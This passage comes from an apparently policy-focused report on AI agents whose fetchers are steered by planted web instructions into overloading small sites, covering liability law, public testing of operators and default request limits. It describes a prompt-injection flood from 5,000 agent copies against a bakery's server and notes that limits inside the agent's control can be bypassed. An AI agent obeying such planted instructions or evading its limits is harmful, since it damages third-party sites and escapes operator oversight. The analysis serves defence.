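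A claim for negligence doesn't require intent. The bakery would have to show that the operator owed it a duty of care, failed to meet it and caused a loss that the law compensates. The operator could reply that someone else deliberately carried out the attack. Courts in England and many American states are also reluctant to compensate purely financial losses when the parties have no contract, and a day's missed orders would probably count as a purely financial loss. Earlier warnings would strengthen the bakery's case by showing that the operator could have foreseen the harm, so a record like Flesch's, with nine attempts to report a flaw, could be valuable evidence.

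The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to minimise the harm their products do to the availability of services on other devices or networks. Manufacturers must also deliver products with secure default settings. As adopted, these duties apply from December 2027 and cover hardware and software sold in the EU, including the remote services a product needs to work. An agent sold as a desktop program would probably be covered, but an assistant used only through a website, and the fetcher behind it, might not be.

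All three kinds of law leave room for argument about how they apply to an operator when a stranger has steered its fetcher. A published standard would reduce that uncertainty, because a court or regulator could compare the operator's conduct with what the industry considers normal. The draft closest to such a standard has expired and excludes these fetchers.

### Testing operators in public

Even without legal power, researchers can put pressure on operators by running the same tests on each of them and publishing the results by name. The tests need repeating because operators change their systems, as Anthropic did while Chen and colleagues were testing. Chen and colleagues have released their test pages, code and data, so others can run the tests again. The original tests cost about $400 in fees, so running all of them every month would cost less than $5,000 a year at the same prices, plus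 the researchers' time.

Since July 2025 Cloudflare has regularly published each AI company's ratio of pages crawled to visitors sent back, and the results are weak evidence that publicity changes behaviour. Chowdhury reports that Anthropic's ratio fell from 286,000 pages per visitor in January 2025 to 38,000 that July, and to below 2,000 a year later. The first fall came before regular publication began, so publicity can't explain it. Part of the later fall came as Anthropic divided its traffic among several crawlers with separate purposes. A company can lower its ratio this way without reducing the load on websites.

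A test of amplification should measure the load from the website's log. It could report the number of requests per question, how the agent or crawler responds to server errors, whether the operator limits requests to each target, and how long the operator takes to answer a complaint. Operators might recognise well-known test sites and treat them more gently, so some tests should use ordinary websites whose owners have agreed to take part.

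Operators could make such tests easier by stating in advance what they intend to send. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose a public card on which an operator describes its agent's identity, purpose and expected request rate. If a company promised on its card to send no more than two requests per second to any one website, researchers could check whether it kept to that limit, and delivery networks could refuse requests above it.

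### Agents on people's own computers

None of these arrangements works well for agents that individuals run. Such an agent has no company to answer complaints about its traffic, and its requests come from an ordinary home connection. Signatures are also hard to use for these agents. If a developer put the same private key in every copy of a program, anyone could extract the key and sign requests as that program. If each copy had its own key, the key could identify that copy's user, which Meunier and Major warn against. The anonymous method that Rescorla and Barnes propose might suit these agents better.

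Developers of popular agents can reach many of these owners through default settings. Suppose 5,000 copies of an agent follow a planted instruction to keep requesting the bakery's pages, and each copy limits itself to one request every ten seconds. The bakery receives

5,000 ÷ 10 = 500 requests per second

which is far more than the 30 its server can handle. A default limit on speed therefore isn't enough. If each copy also stops after 100 requests to one website in a day, the flood lasts at most

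100 × 10 = 1,000 seconds

or about 17 minutes. Without the daily limit, it could continue until somebody removed the instruction and every agent stopped. Most owners would never notice a limit of 100 pages a day, and those who needed more could raise it for a particular site.

These limits have to sit outside the part of the computer that the agent controls. Otherwise, an attacker who gets the agent to run a program can send requests that bypass them. A container like NanoClaw's could enforce the limits if it also restricted the agent's access to the internet. Automatic updates should be on by default so existing copies receive the new limits.

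It is less clear who could require developers to do this. The Cyber Resilience Act's duties for manufacturers don't cover free software developed outside any commercial activity, which may include some agents. Marketplaces could refuse to list add-ons that remove the limits. Many self-hosted agents send requests to models on AI companies' servers, so those companies could make safe defaults a condition of using their models. However, an agent's owner could switch to an open-weight model and run it at home.
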